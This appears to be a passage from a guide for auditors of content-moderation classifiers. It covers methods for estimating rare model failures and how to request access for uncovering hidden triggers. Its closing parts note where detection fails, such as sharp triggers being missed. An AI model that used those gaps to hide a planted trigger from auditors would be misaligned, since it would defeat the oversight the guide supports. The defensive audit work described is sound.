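Access to a model's internals may also help estimate failure rates that are too low for random testing to measure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how likely small language models were to choose a particular next token when given random inputs from a specified distribution. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing. They used more than four billion random inputs to check the estimates.

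One of their approaches is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the failure is more common, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is an input's probability in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the new one, each failure counts as

p(x) / q(x).

Suppose a classifier fails whenever a certain word appears, and one text in a million contains it. The auditor draws 1,000 texts from a distribution in which one in ten contains the word, with everything else unchanged. About 100 of them fail. To correct for the oversampling, the auditor weights each failure by 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Sampling from the original distribution would take about three million texts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

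In practice the auditor doesn't know which word to make more common. Wu and Hilton use the weights to calculate which tokens push the model towards the rare output, then sample those tokens more often. A second version changes one token at a time within a whole text, which helps when tokens matter only in combination. If neither search finds an input that causes the rare output, the estimate is zero, however common the failure is.

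The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. It splits each recorded state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones. Both this approach and importance sampling did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best overall.

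*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with a series of easier steps. The method starts with many internal states and keeps those closest to producing the rare output. It makes slightly varied copies of these, then repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the states pass at each of six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Its accuracy depends on how closely the varied states resemble those that real inputs would produce.

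Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new measure for scoring such estimates. The main earlier measure was undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using known true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. The new measure allows zeros and lets the user decide how heavily to penalise underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the earlier extrapolation method on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that an auditor looking for dangerous failures might prefer.

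Neither study gives an auditor a tool for a deployed classifier yet. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, such as random English words. Words in real text aren't independent. If three words each make up one in 1,000 words, independence implies that they appear in a given order at only one position in a billion, but people might write that phrase every day. Importance sampling also needs the exact probability of every input, which nobody has for a platform's posts. Parulekar and Liu's method doesn't need these probabilities, so an auditor could in principle apply it to logged texts, but it would probably miss a sharp trigger, like the forecasts from near misses described earlier.

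### Which access to request first

Every kind of access reduces the operator's privacy or secrecy somewhat, but the operator can limit the loss by running part of the audit itself or hosting it on its own machines.

| Access | What the operator risks exposing | A way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, keyword lists and change records | Rules that users could exploit, and the names of staff | The auditor reads them on site |
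| Scores | How close a text is to the threshold | The operator enables scores only for the auditor's test account |
| Logs and appeals | Users' messages and account details | The operator replays the logs on its own machines and returns counts of phrases |
| Training data | Personal information, licensed text and annotators' identities | The operator runs the auditor's searches and returns matching examples |
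| Weights | The model itself and any training text it memorised | The auditor runs the scanner on the operator's machines |

An auditor with no candidate condition to test should still start with the keyword lists, prompts and change records, which contain relatively little personal information. Scores are also worth requesting early, because the operator may only need to change a setting to provide them.

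Logs are usually the best thing to request next, because replaying them tests the whole system and can reveal phrases that matter to real users. They are also the most intrusive thing to request. Sending support tickets to a second model on another company's servers would disclose customers' messages to that company, so the operator should run the second model locally. To protect individuals, the operator might also want to withhold any phrase that appears in fewer than 20 tickets, but that would hide "bought in Leeds", which appeared in 12. Removing all names could also hide a trigger, since a trigger can be a name. A reasonable compromise is to let the auditor inspect the withheld phrases on site without taking a copy.

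If a paired test has already confirmed a trigger and the dispute is about who put it there, the auditor should ask for the change records and a search of the training data before asking for the weights. If the operator downloaded a fine-tuned model from a public repository, it makes sense to start with the weights, because the operator may have no training records and anyone can already scan the public files without exposing a user's message or a trade secret.
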